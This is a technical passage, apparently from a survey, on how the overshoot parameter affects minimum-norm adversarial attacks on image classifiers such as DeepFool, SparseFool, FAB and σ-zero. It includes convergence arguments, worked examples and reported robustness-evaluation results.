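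The proof by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues guarantees only that the iterates converge to a point on the boundary, so the attack still needs the overshoot to change the decision.

Once the steps have converged, the overshoot adds a fraction η to the length of the displacement. A smaller η reduces this excess but usually requires another iteration or two. In the example, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.02 takes one more step and cuts the excess from 6.1% to 1.9%. For measuring distances, the smaller excess is usually worth the extra iterations.

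Rounding sets a lower limit on the overshoot factor η. If a linear classifier scores the original class 5 points above the new class and η is 0.00001, the new class ends up ahead by only 0.00005. Single-precision numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, and a deep network accumulates rounding errors over many layers, so the decision could change back when another machine runs the same network. Saving the image with 256 levels per colour channel rounds much more coarsely and could undo even an overshoot of ordinary size.

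### Where to apply the factor

An attack can apply the overshoot in three places:

- **The final total.** The attack runs until an unextended point changes class, then multiplies the total displacement by 1 + η. This is the procedure in the DeepFool paper.
- **The tested point.** After each step, the attack tests x₀ + (1 + η)r. If the decision has not changed, it continues from the unextended point x₀ + r.
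- **Every step.** The attack multiplies each linearised step by 1 + η and computes the next gradient at the point it reaches.

If the first linearised step crosses the boundary unaided, all three give the same result. They differ when the steps stop short. In the concave example, an attack that extends only the final total has to rely on its iteration limit. Assuming that its steps have converged by then, the end points and their excess are:

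| η | Final total | Tested point | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.410 (2.0%) | 1.409 after 3 steps (1.9%) | 1.3821 after 3 steps (0.01%) |
| 0.1 | 1.520 (10%) | 1.467 after 2 steps (6.1%) | 1.3823 after 3 steps (0.02%) |
| 0.4 | 1.935 (40%) | 1.400 after 1 step (1.3%) | 1.400 after 1 step (1.3%) |

Extending only the final total makes the excess easy to predict, because it equals η once the steps have converged. Extending the tested point can end the attack sooner but doesn't change the path, since each new step still starts from the unextended point.

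Extending every step gives the smallest excess here when η is small, because the last step is short and lengthening it by 2% adds almost nothing. However, it also leaves a tiny margin. With η = 0.02, the attack ends where f is about 0.00006, compared with 0.012 when it extends the tested point, so rounding is much more likely to undo the smaller margin.

The condition for crossing is also different. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. After a step of 1 + η times the usual length, the margin is at least

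η|f(xₙ)| − L(1 + η)²f(xₙ)² / (2‖∇f(xₙ)‖²).

The first term is the margin that a linear function would have, and the second is the most that curvature can take away. The step is certain to cross once

|f(xₙ)| < 2η‖∇f(xₙ)‖² / (L(1 + η)²).

In the example, L is 0.4. With η = 0.1, the first step goes to 1.1, where |f| is 0.142. This is above the limit of 0.130, so the second step just fails to cross. After the second step, |f| is 0.0014, far below the new limit, so the third step crosses and the attack succeeds.

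Croce and Hein extend every step in their attack, FAB. They observe empirically that a small extrapolation helps the attack cross the decision boundary faster, but they do not derive this result.

Extending every step also changes where the attack computes its gradients, so when the input has many values, the attack can take a different path and even reach a different class. This sometimes lets an attack succeed even though its overshoot is too large. With η = 3, extending every step in the concave example takes the input to 4, past the far boundary. The gradient there points back, and the next step lands at 2.667, where the decision has changed, but the perturbation is 93% longer than necessary.

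### Relaxation methods for linear inequalities

In *The Relaxation Method for Linear Inequalities*, Motzkin and Schoenberg (1954) studied steps beyond a projection long before adversarial attacks. Their method looks for a point that satisfies a system of linear inequalities, each of which allows the points on one side of a hyperplane. At each step, it picks the inequality whose allowed side is farthest from the current point, projects the point onto that inequality's hyperplane, and multiplies the move by λ. A factor of 1 gives the projection and a factor of 2 gives the point's mirror image across the hyperplane, so λ corresponds to 1 + η applied at every step.

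A targeted attack on a linear classifier is a problem of this kind, because the target class has to outscore every other class at once.

Motzkin and Schoenberg credit Agmon with proving that, for λ between 0 and 2, the method either finishes or converges to a point on the edge of the target region. They also prove that it always finishes when λ = 2, if the region has full dimension (is not confined to a hyperplane). No λ between 0 and 2 has this property, so applying an overshoot η below 1 to every step doesn't guarantee success, even when all the functions are linear.

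A small example shows how the method can fail. Let the target region be the points with x₂ ≤ 0 and 3x₂ ≥ x₁, a narrow wedge with its corner at the origin. Start at (2, 2) with λ = 1.5:

1. The point violates x₂ ≤ 0. Its projection is (2, 0), and the longer step goes to (2, −1).
2. The new point violates 3x₂ ≥ x₁. The longer step across that line goes to (1.25, 1.25).

The point (1.25, 1.25) lies in the same direction from the corner as (2, 2), at 62.5% of the distance. The two steps therefore repeat at a smaller scale each time, and the method approaches the corner without entering the wedge. With λ = 2, the method enters the wedge after eight reflections.

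The proof for λ = 2 uses distances. No reflection moves the current point farther from any point of the target region. If the sequence never ended, it would converge to a point on the region's edge. Since there are finitely many hyperplanes, the method would eventually use only those that pass through this limit. But reflecting in such a hyperplane leaves the distance to the limit unchanged, so the sequence could not converge to it.

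This guarantee is of little use for measuring robustness. In the wedge example, the reflections end at (−2.76, −0.61), which is 5.43 units from the start. The nearest point of the wedge is its corner, 2.83 units away, so the final displacement is 92% longer than necessary. On a single linear boundary, λ = 2 always gives a perturbation twice the minimal length.

Later work mostly keeps λ below 2. In their textbook *Parallel Optimization*, Censor and Zenios (1997) keep it strictly between 0 and 2. For a system that has a solution, *A Sampling Kaczmarz-Motzkin Algorithm for Linear Feasibility* (2016) gives a linear convergence rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. *On Chubanov's method for Linear Programming* (2012) notes that the original method converged poorly in practice.

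### Adding a distance instead of a percentage

In the wedge example, the steps shrink towards zero, and an overshoot proportional to them shrinks just as fast. Adding a fixed distance to each step avoids this. If each projection goes an extra 0.5 units, the method enters the wedge after 24 steps.

Bauschke, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *On the Finite Convergence of a Projected Cutter Method*, study this kind of overshoot for a convex target region. Apart from a sign, one of the projections they cover has the same formula as DeepFool's two-class step. They add a distance rₙ to step n, and they prove that the method finishes in finitely many steps if three conditions hold:

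- The region has an interior.
- The distances rₙ tend to zero.
- The sum of the distances is infinite.

Distances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last two conditions.

Bauschke and colleagues give a counterexample in which the extra distances shrink too fast for the method to finish. With this report's sign convention, f(x) = 1 − x², the original class lies outside the interval from −1 to 1, and the attack can start at x = 2. Plain linearised steps lead to 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, but never reach 1. If each step also includes an extra distance of exactly half the remaining gap, the method reaches 1.125 and then 1.0035, but still never reaches 1.

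Multiplying each of these steps by 1.02 gives the points 1.235, 1.018 and 0.9998, so the third step crosses the boundary. Near a single smooth boundary, the gap left by a linearised step is roughly proportional to the square of the step's length, so an overshoot of 2% eventually exceeds the gap as the steps get shorter. Near the corner of the wedge, the gap shrinks only in proportion to the step, so a fixed percentage may never be enough.

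Kolobov, Reich and Zalas (2021), in *Finitely Convergent Iterative Methods with Overrelaxations Revisited*, weaken the requirement that the extra distances have an infinite sum. The sum may be finite if the distances shrink more slowly than any geometric sequence, as 1/n² does, and the projections satisfy a regularity condition. *Finitely Convergent Deterministic and Stochastic Iterative Methods for Solving Convex Feasibility Problems* (2019) lists results that allow a constant extra distance, provided that the target region contains a ball with a radius of at least twice that distance. If the extra distance is too large for the region, the step may carry the point out the other side.

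DeepFool's overshoot of the total displacement r is more like a constant extra distance than like relaxation, because the extension ηr stops shrinking once the steps have converged. The theorems still don't apply to it directly, since they assume that the next step starts from the extended point.

### Which assumptions fail for networks

The target region is generally not convex. For one pair of classes, it is the set where f ≥ 0, which is convex if f is concave. The theorems therefore cover a case in which the overshoot is needed, but a network's margin function can be convex in some places and concave in others. With several classes, the region that an untargeted attack aims for is not convex even if the scores are linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as the complement of a polyhedron. A single step to the nearest face is still enough in the linear case, but the convex theorems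 do not apply directly.

The proofs rely on convexity because a convex target region lies entirely on one side of each linearised boundary, so a projection brings the input closer to every point of the region. For a network, the linearised boundary can cut through the target region, and a step may then move the input away from the part of the region that was nearest to it.

The proof for λ = 2 also assumes a fixed, finite set of hyperplanes, while linearising a network can produce a new hyperplane at each point. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, but each one describes the boundary only within its own part of the input space. Motzkin and Schoenberg give a version for bounded convex regions that doesn't need a finite set. It reflects the current point through the nearest point of the target region, but finding that point for the original input would already solve the attacker's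 problem.

The assumption that the target region has an interior usually holds. The scores of ordinary networks are continuous, so if an input has a strictly positive margin, nearby inputs do too. However, nobody knows in advance how large a ball fits inside the region.

Some results on nonlinear inequalities rely on fast convergence instead. In *On the finite solution of nonlinear inequalities*, Polak and Mayne (1979) combine Newton's method with systematic enlargement of the feasible region to find a solution in finitely many steps. They say their method depends crucially on superlinear convergence, in which the error shrinks by a growing factor at each step. *On the solution of nonlinear inequalities in a finite number of iterations* (1985) modifies Newton's method by using a linear program to choose each direction, and proves that this method also finishes in finitely many steps under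 suitable assumptions. For DeepFool, the corresponding argument is the crossing condition, which guarantees success for a small η only if the steps converge to the boundary.

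## SparseFool: a measured trade-off between overshoot and success

A sparse attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible, however much each one changes. It minimises the ℓ0 "norm", the number of non-zero entries in the perturbation. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) compares such a change to a few raindrops on a stop sign.

Minimising this count is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even a 32 × 32 image has more than 10²³ possible sets of ten pixels. The usual substitute is the ℓ1 norm, which also favours few changes. Since each ℓ1 step changes only one input value, DeepFool with that step seems usable as a sparse attack without further modification.

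Modas and colleagues tried this on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The attack succeeded on almost 100% of images and changed only 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. But it did not keep pixel values within the permitted range of 0 to 255. When they clipped the images to that range, the success rate fell to 13%, and clipping inside the loop did not help. A sparse perturbation depends on a few very large changes, so clipping removes much of its effect, whereas it does little harm to the many small changes in a typical ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbation.

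### Why a sparse step can miss

SparseFool relies on earlier evidence that the decision boundaries of deep networks curve very little near ordinary images. Modas and colleagues expected a single sparse step to the boundary to be enough, as it would be if the boundary were flat. They found that one step often failed, because the boundary is only locally flat and a sparse step can leave the flat region.

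Sparse steps are long in Euclidean terms. If the gradient of the margin function has 3,072 entries of equal size, the ℓ2 step spreads the change over all of them. A step that closes the same gap by changing only 30 entries is about 10 times as long (√(3072/30)). Real gradients are uneven, so the difference is smaller if the attack picks the largest entries.

Over such a distance, even slight curvature matters. Let u be the distance moved straight towards the boundary and v the distance moved sideways, with f = u − 1 − 0.002v². The nearest boundary point is 1 unit away, at v = 0. One unit to the side, the boundary is only 0.002 further forward. But a sparse step that moves 10 units sideways for every unit forward ends at u = 1 and v = 10, where f is −0.2. Along this direction, f follows the concave function −1 + t − 0.2t² from the earlier overshoot example, so the step must be 38% longer to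 cross the boundary.

### The algorithm

SparseFool repeats four steps until the decision changes:

1. Run ℓ2 DeepFool from the current image x to find a point x_B just across the boundary.
2. Compute the gradient of the new class's margin function at x_B. This vector, w, estimates the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary.
3. Find the smallest ℓ1 change that reaches the hyperplane through x_B with normal w, while keeping every pixel value within its limits.
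4. Move to the resulting image.

SparseFool linearises the margin function at a point x_B next to the boundary, whereas DeepFool linearises it at the current image. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, derives the hyperplane from a first-order expansion at x_B. The two scores are almost equal there, so their difference drops out and the hyperplane is wᵀ(x − x_B) = 0.

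The solver in step 3 changes one input value at a time. It picks the value with the largest weight in w and changes it just enough to reach the hyperplane. If that change would take the value past its limit, the solver stops at the limit, sets that value aside and continues with the next largest weight.

Suppose an input has four values, all equal to 0.5 and limited to the range from 0 to 1. The weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the margin has to rise by 3. The first value alone would have to increase by 0.75, but it can only increase by 0.5, which raises the margin by 2. Increasing the second value by 0.333 raises the margin by the remaining 1. The final change is (0.5, 0.333, 0, 0).

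The solver uses the largest weights first, so it finds the smallest ℓ1 change for the given hyperplane, but that change does not always involve the fewest values. For example, a gap of 2 might have to be closed using one value with weight 4 that can rise by only 0.1 and another with weight 3 that can rise by 1. The solver raises the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.533, for an ℓ1 length of 0.633. Raising only the second value by 0.667 would also close the gap, with a slightly greater ℓ1 length but one changed value instead of two.

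### What λ changes

Modas and colleagues found that SparseFool converges better if it aims beyond the boundary. They replace x_B in step 3 with the point

x + λ(x_B − x), where λ ≥ 1,

and keep the normal w computed at x_B. The hyperplane moves away from the image without changing its orientation, and the linear gap that the solver has to close becomes λ times as large. In terms of the overshoot, λ = 1 + η, so λ = 3 means η = 2. The factor applies to the DeepFool displacement, which the solver uses only to place the hyperplane.

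Without pixel limits, moving the hyperplane would simply lengthen the one-value ℓ1 step by a factor of λ. With limits, the two operations differ. In the four-value example, a factor of 1.5 gives:

| Procedure | Change | Margin gained | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | (0.5, 0.333, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Finished change multiplied by 1.5, then clipped | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 2 |
| λ = 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 4.5 | 3 |

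Lengthening a finished perturbation never changes additional pixels, and it has no effect on pixels already at their limits. Moving the hyperplane makes the solver change more pixels, which makes the perturbation less sparse. If the solver needs ten full-sized changes at λ = 1 and every value can change by the same amount, it needs at least thirty at λ = 3, because the additional values have weights no larger than those of the first ten. The difference over a whole run may be smaller, since an attack with λ = 1 may need several iterations and change new pixels in each.

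A large λ can also put the hyperplane out of reach. The four values can raise the margin by at most 5, so no valid input reaches the hyperplane if λ is above 1.67. The solver then pushes every value to its limit.

Setting λ = 3 in the library adversarial-attacks-pytorch does not specify quite the same attack as λ = 3 in the paper. The library measures the displacement from the original image, whereas the published algorithm measures it from the current one. The library also computes the normal at the pushed-out point instead of at x_B. After the solver finishes, the library multiplies the total change by a second factor, 1 + η, and clips the result, so its users have two overshoots to report.

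### The λ experiments

Few studies vary an attack's overshoot and measure the effect on success. Modas and colleagues did so for SparseFool on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded the success rate, the share of pixels changed and the average number of iterations. The experiment uses 1,000 images in one version of the paper and 4,000 in the thesis.

In SparseFool, values of the overshoot parameter λ close to 1 change fewer pixels but lower the success rate and require more iterations. With higher values, the attack converges quickly, sometimes in a single iteration, but changes more pixels. The paper plots these results as curves and describes only the general trends in the text. It doesn't give a λ at which success levels off or the number of extra pixels changed at that value.

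The lower success rate near λ = 1 also depends on when the software stops iterating. SparseFool's published loop, like DeepFool's, has no iteration limit, so any failure comes from a stopping rule in the software. A larger iteration limit might turn some of those failures into successes, so an evaluator who compares values of λ should report the limit too.

The thesis uses λ = 1 for MNIST and λ = 3 for CIFAR-10 in its main experiments. These settings give some idea of how much overshoot was enough, although they differ in dataset and network as well as in λ. The main results, including those for ImageNet, were:

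| Dataset and network | Success rate | Median share of pixels changed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet (λ = 1) | 99.93% | 1.66% | 0.14 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 (λ = 3) | 100% | 1.07% | 0.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (λ = 3) | 100% | 1.27% | 0.69 s |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 0.18% | 5.09 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 100% | 0.23% | 8.07 s |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 100% | 0.29% | 10.07 s |
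| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 100% | 0.14% | 4.94 s |

Without moving the hyperplane, the attack failed on only 7 of 10,000 MNIST images, so a larger λ could hardly have raised the success rate for that network. On CIFAR-10, η = 2 was enough for 100% success rates, but a smaller value might have worked just as well.

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed far more pixels than necessary. Modas and colleagues compared it with the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that they ran with one pixel, then two, and so on until it succeeded. On 100 images, the one-pixel attack changed a median of 0.15% of the pixels on VGG-19 and 0.2% on ResNet-18, about one-seventh and one-sixth of the percentages for SparseFool. It took 103 and 167 seconds per image, hundreds of times as long as SparseFool. On MNIST, however, the one-pixel attack changed 9.43% of the pixels, far more than SparseFool. Modas and colleagues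 attribute the extra pixels SparseFool changed on CIFAR-10 to its use of the ℓ1 norm and a linear boundary.

SparseFool also changed fewer pixels than JSMA, an attack that selects pixels by how strongly they affect the scores. JSMA changed a median of 4.85% of pixels on MNIST, and 2.25% and 3.91% on the two CIFAR-10 networks. The comparison favours SparseFool because JSMA targeted a randomly chosen class, while SparseFool could move towards the nearest one, although any change of class counted as a success for JSMA.

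Another SparseFool experiment limited how much each pixel value could change. On 100 ImageNet images and ResNet-101, the success rate was always 100%, and the share of changed pixels stayed almost constant for limits above about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. Tighter limits increased the number of changed pixels, as the solver's construction would suggest. Reported sparsity therefore depends on the pixel limits as well as on λ.

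### Lengthening finished perturbations

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured the effect of the other kind of overshoot. They computed ordinary DeepFool perturbations for 2,000 ImageNet images on AlexNet, an older image classifier, and tested them on a modified version of the network that first shrinks each image and enlarges it back to 227 × 227 pixels. Resizing removes part of each perturbation, so they multiplied the finished perturbations by factors from 1 to 10.

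Expressed as extra overshoot η, their success rates were:

| Reduced image width | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 | η = 4 | η = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 32.75% | 77.25% | 88.95% | 92.20% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 35.55% | 58.35% | 77.90% | 85.95% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 36.15% | 49.80% | 66.20% | 76.90% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
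| 100 | 41.65% | 49.25% | 59.95% | 68.05% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

At a width of 200 pixels, doubling the perturbations raised the success rate by 44.5 percentage points, but doubling them again, from η = 1 to η = 3, added only 15. The attack needed more overshoot at smaller widths. To reach a success rate of about 75%, it needed η = 1 at a width of 200, η = 2 at 150, η = 3 at 120 and η = 4 at 100. Even perturbations ten times their original length did not bring the rate to 100% at any reduced width.

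The success rates at η = 0 rise as the images get coarser, although the perturbations should be getting weaker. Resizing alone probably changes some predictions, since the network's accuracy falls from 57.75% without reduction to 48.10% at a width of 100. The success rates may therefore include images whose class would have changed without an attack.

The experiment gives little evidence about how much overshoot an attack needs on the network for which it computes its steps, because the perturbations already succeeded on every image on the unmodified network. The extra length compensates for the difference between the two networks rather than for a curved boundary. Jetley and colleagues also found shorter perturbations that worked on the modified network by confining DeepFool's steps to directions that survive the resizing. Attacking the modified network directly is a better way to measure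 the distance to its boundary than stretching perturbations made for another network.

### σ-zero and newer sparse attacks

The stronger sparse attacks published since SparseFool minimise the number of changed values more directly. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can reduce it. Each change δᵢ contributes

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

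with σ = 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, close to the true count of 1, while a change of 0.01 counts as only 0.09. Gradient descent can therefore leave many tiny changes in place at little cost. To remove them, σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero at each iteration.

The attack raises this threshold when the current image is misclassified, which removes more changes. It lowers the threshold when the image is classified correctly, and gradient descent pushes the image towards misclassification again. The attack can cross the boundary many times, and it returns the successful perturbation with the fewest changed values. SparseFool stops the first time it crosses the boundary and never removes a change that has become unnecessary.

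The *σ-zero* paper compares the attack with SparseFool on adversarially trained networks. Its counts treat each colour channel separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784. As in *AttackBench*, images that the network already misclassifies count as successes. In the table, M1 and M2 are MNIST networks and C1 to C4 are CIFAR-10 networks, of which C3 and C4 were trained to resist ℓ1 attacks:

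| Network | SparseFool, success with at most 50 changes | SparseFool, success with no limit | SparseFool, median changes | σ-zero, success with at most 50 changes | σ-zero, median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 6.8% | 97.0% | 469 | 99.98% | 16 |
| M2 | 1.2% | 91.7% | 463 | 100% | 9 |
| C1 | 18.8% | 56.4% | 3,072 | 95.4% | 11 |
| C2 | 21.2% | 98.7% | 3,070 | 97.6% | 15 |
| C3 | 24.4% | 58.3% | 3,072 | 73.0% | 32 |
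| C4 | 43.1% | 91.1% | 69 | 82.9% | 20 |

With no limit on the number of changes, σ-zero succeeded on every image. SparseFool's median on C1 and C3 was 3,072 changes, which is every value in the image.

These results are hard to reconcile with the original SparseFool experiments. Modas and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed a median of 2.44% of the pixels, which is about 25 pixels, or at most 75 colour values. The two papers used different networks, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a fortyfold gap. Cinà and colleagues used default settings from existing implementations, so the cause could also be the software or a λ that does not suit these networks. If a nominally sparse attack changes the whole image, an evaluator should check its settings before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

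σ-zero also changed fewer values than FMN, the minimum-norm attack by Pintor and colleagues. The median was 11 for σ-zero and 26 for FMN on C1, and 32 and 52 on C3. The attack closest to σ-zero in sparsity was one by Brendel and Bethge, which starts from an image of another class and follows the boundary back towards the original. It changed a median of 16 values on C1 and 34 on C3. On a standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet, it changed a median of 7 values in 232 seconds per image, while σ-zero changed 5 in about 1.2 seconds.

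Cinà and colleagues also tested attacks that search within a fixed number of changes. σ-zero did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was C4, where one version of Sparse-PGD, a projected-gradient attack, succeeded on 84.6% of images with at most 50 changes, compared with 82.7% for σ-zero. It therefore makes sense to run both when testing robustness at one fixed limit. In the *AttackBench* comparison, σ-zero came close to the best result obtained by combining all the ℓ0 attacks tested.

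In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin et al. report that their newer attack produces sparser perturbations than earlier attacks and transfers better to other networks. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead concerns changes concentrated in groups of pixels. Among attacks on individual values, it singles out Gradual Sparse Attack, which starts with a dense perturbation and makes it sparser step by step.

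The choice of sparsity measure can reverse a comparison between attacks. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares ℓ1-APGD, a fixed-budget ℓ1 attack, with AFW, an attack based on Frank–Wolfe optimisation and run with a norm of p = 1.01. ℓ1-APGD produced sparser perturbations by one measure, but AFW changed fewer values on most networks.

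## FAB: stepping past the boundary and then pulling back

DeepFool and SparseFool both stop as soon as the decision changes. Croce and Hein see this as DeepFool's main weakness, because the method moves quickly towards the boundary without favouring boundary points close to the original input.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool but pulls every step towards the original input. It also continues after crossing the boundary, usually for 100 iterations, and returns the shortest successful perturbation it found. It has versions for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

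### One iteration

Let x₀ be the original input and xᵢ the current point. An iteration has four steps:

1. Linearise the margin functions at xᵢ and pick the class whose linear boundary is nearest, as DeepFool does.
2. Project both xᵢ and x₀ onto that linear boundary, staying within the permitted pixel range. Call the two displacements d and d₀.
3. Multiply both displacements by 1 + η, mix the two end points, and clip the result to the pixel range:
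   xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xᵢ + (1 + η)d) + α(x₀ + (1 + η)d₀).
4. If the class has changed, save the new point if it is the closest to x₀ so far. Then take a backward step, which keeps only a fraction β = 0.9 of the displacement from x₀.

With α = 0, step 3 is a DeepFool step with the overshoot applied every time. With α = 1, the attack would jump to the point of the linear boundary nearest to the original input. That would be the right answer if the boundary were flat, but the linear approximation comes from xᵢ and may be poor near x₀. Croce and Hein therefore set the weight from the two distances and cap it:

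α = min{‖d‖ / (‖d‖ + ‖d₀‖), α_max}.

When xᵢ is almost on the boundary, ‖d‖ is small and the attack stays near xᵢ. The cap α_max is 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Suppose the boundary is the line x₂ = 1, the original input is (0, 0) and the current point is (2, 0.5). The projections are (2, 1) and (0, 1), so ‖d‖ = 0.5 and ‖d₀‖ = 1. The formula gives a weight of 0.333, which the cap reduces to 0.1. With η = 0.05, the extended points are (2, 1.025) and (0, 1.05), and the mixture is

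0.9 × (2, 1.025) + 0.1 × (0, 1.05) = (1.8, 1.0275).

This point is across the boundary, 2.07 units from the original. The backward step moves it to (1.62, 0.925), which is 1.87 units from the original and just inside the original class. The next iteration starts there. DeepFool would have gone from (2, 0.5) to (2, 1), 2.24 units from the original, and stopped there after its overshoot.

Each further iteration reduces the sideways part, by about 18% once the weight settles. The tenth iteration, counting the one above as the first, reaches the other side at a distance of about 1.06, close to the minimum of 1.

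### Projection within the pixel range

Croce and Hein also criticise DeepFool for projecting first and clipping afterwards, since clipping can leave the point short of the linear boundary. Suppose an input is (0.9, 0.5), with values limited to between 0 and 1, the gradient is (4, 3), and the margin has to rise by 1.25. The ordinary ℓ2 step is (0.2, 0.15). Clipping reduces it to (0.1, 0.15), which raises the margin by only 0.85. FAB's projection raises the first value to its limit and increases the second by more to compensate, giving a step of (0.1, 0.283), which raises the margin by the full 1.25.

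For each of the three norms, finding an exact solution takes about as much computation as sorting the input values. If no valid input reaches the linear boundary, FAB moves every value with a non-zero weight to whichever of its limits brings the point closer to the boundary.

The overshoot can push values out of range again, so FAB still clips them at the end of the step. In the example, the first value is already at its limit, so it gets no overshoot. The effective overshoot may therefore be smaller than the nominal one on images with many black or white pixels.

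### The final search

After the last iteration, FAB shortens the best perturbation along its own direction. Let x_out be the best adversarial point, where f is positive, and x₀ the original, where f is negative. If f is linear between them, then moving a fraction t of the way back from x_out gives a margin of

f(x_out) − t(f(x_out) − f(x₀)).

This is zero at

t = f(x_out) / (f(x_out) − f(x₀)).

Since f(x₀) is negative, the denominator is the sum of the two absolute margins, and t lies between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein print a plus sign between the two margins, which must be a misprint. With margins of 1 and −4, the correct fraction is 1/5, but the printed formula gives −1/3 and moves the point farther from the original input. With margins of 4 and −1, the printed formula gives 4/3 and moves the point past the original input. If the margins are equal and opposite, it divides by zero.

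Because f is not quite linear, FAB applies the formula three times. Each time, the trial point replaces x_out if it is adversarial, and the other end of the segment if it is not.

This search never moves x_out when f is convex along the segment, because the straight line between the two ends lies above f and every trial point falls on the original side. For example, the first DeepFool step on the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 crosses the boundary at 0.7886 of its length. The three trial points, at 0.746, 0.787 and 0.7885, all fall short, so the search returns the full step, which is 27% longer than necessary. Three rounds of bisection would return 0.875 of the step, an excess of 11%. An evaluator can combine the two methods, or lengthen the last trial point very slightly and test it.

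Croce and Hein also tried searching after every new adversarial point instead of only at the end. They found no significant improvement overall, probably because the iterations had already brought the points close to the boundary.

### Restarts and cost

FAB is deterministic if it starts from the original input. To explore other parts of the boundary, it can restart from a random point near that input. The point's distance from the input is half the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, or half a preset limit if that is smaller.

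A variant called targeted FAB uses the boundary with one fixed class instead of the nearest boundary, and runs once for each alternative class. Each run still accepts any change of class. This addresses DeepFool's greedy choice of class, because a boundary that looks far away at first still gets its own run. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, ten restarts of ordinary FAB reduced accuracy under attack to 45.28%, and five restarts of the targeted version reduced it to 44.51%.

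Each iteration needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, so 100 iterations take far more computation than DeepFool's usual two or three. Pintor and colleagues consider the projection a relatively compute-intensive part of each step, while Croce and Hein say it takes much less computation than the passes through the network unless the network is shallow.

### How much the overshoot matters

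In DeepFool, the overshoot stays in the final perturbation. FAB removes most of it. On a flat boundary 1 unit away, starting from the original input with a weight cap of 0.1, the results are:

| η | Excess after the first step | Smallest excess in the first three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lands on the tie | lands on the tie |
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.9% |

The final search would then remove the remaining excess, apart from rounding. Even before that search, raising the overshoot from 0.02 to 0.3 makes a difference of only 0.6 percentage points. With no overshoot, the attack reaches the tie, where d and α both become zero, and stays there without changing the decision.

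A large η can add an iteration. The backward step returns the point to the original side only if the point is less than 11% past the boundary, because 1/0.9 is about 1.11. With η = 0.3, the first backward step ends at 1.17, still beyond the boundary. The next projection points back towards the original, and its overshoot moves the input to 0.984. The third step crosses the boundary again and reaches 1.009.

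In an attack that later pulls back, the overshoot mainly affects how quickly and reliably the attack crosses the boundary, and has much less effect on the size of the final perturbation. For a flat boundary, this follows from the algorithm. The evidence from networks is weaker because Croce and Hein do not report a test that varies only the overshoot parameter η.

They use the same η for all three norms: 0.05 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.3 on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into a few broad classes. An earlier version of the paper used 0.05 on Restricted ImageNet too, which allows a rough comparison. For the ordinarily trained classifier and a single run of FAB, the share of images still classified correctly was:

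| Perturbation limit | Earlier version, η = 0.05 | Later version, η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 49.6% | 39.6% |
| ℓ∞, 0.75/255 | 28.0% | 14.2% |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 17.4% | 3.6% |
| ℓ2, 0.4 | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 18.0% | 19.0% |

The DeepFool results are identical in the two versions, so the classifiers and images were probably the same. The ℓ∞ attack became much stronger, while the ℓ2 attack became slightly weaker, with its figures rising by at most 1.4 percentage points across all three Restricted ImageNet classifiers. This fits the idea that a larger overshoot can make the attack more reliable while only slightly increasing the size of the perturbations. But η may not be the only thing that changed, because the CIFAR-10 results also shifted by less than two points even though η stayed at 0.05.

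Other researchers have tuned FAB's overshoot. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) uses an automated search to set η between 0 and 0.2 and β between 0.7 and 1. Pintor and colleagues tuned η and α_max when they compared FAB with their own attack. Both studies were looking for strong settings, so neither isolates the effect of the overshoot.

### The ablation against DeepFool

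To find out which changes matter, Croce and Hein compared DeepFool with partial and full versions of FAB under ℓ∞, on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. One partial version had the weighted mix but no backward step. Another had the backward step but no pull towards the original (α_max = 0). The full attack had α_max = 0.1. They ran these last two both without restarts and with 100.

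Adding the weighted mix was already enough to beat DeepFool. With the backward step in place, α_max = 0.1 gave better results than α_max = 0, and restarts helped further. The authors conclude that every addition contributed. They present the ablation as curves, but the earlier version of the paper also gives figures for DeepFool and the full attack on the same MNIST classifier. The share of images still classified correctly was:

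| ℓ∞ limit | DeepFool | FAB, one run | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.9% | 91.2% | 88.4% |
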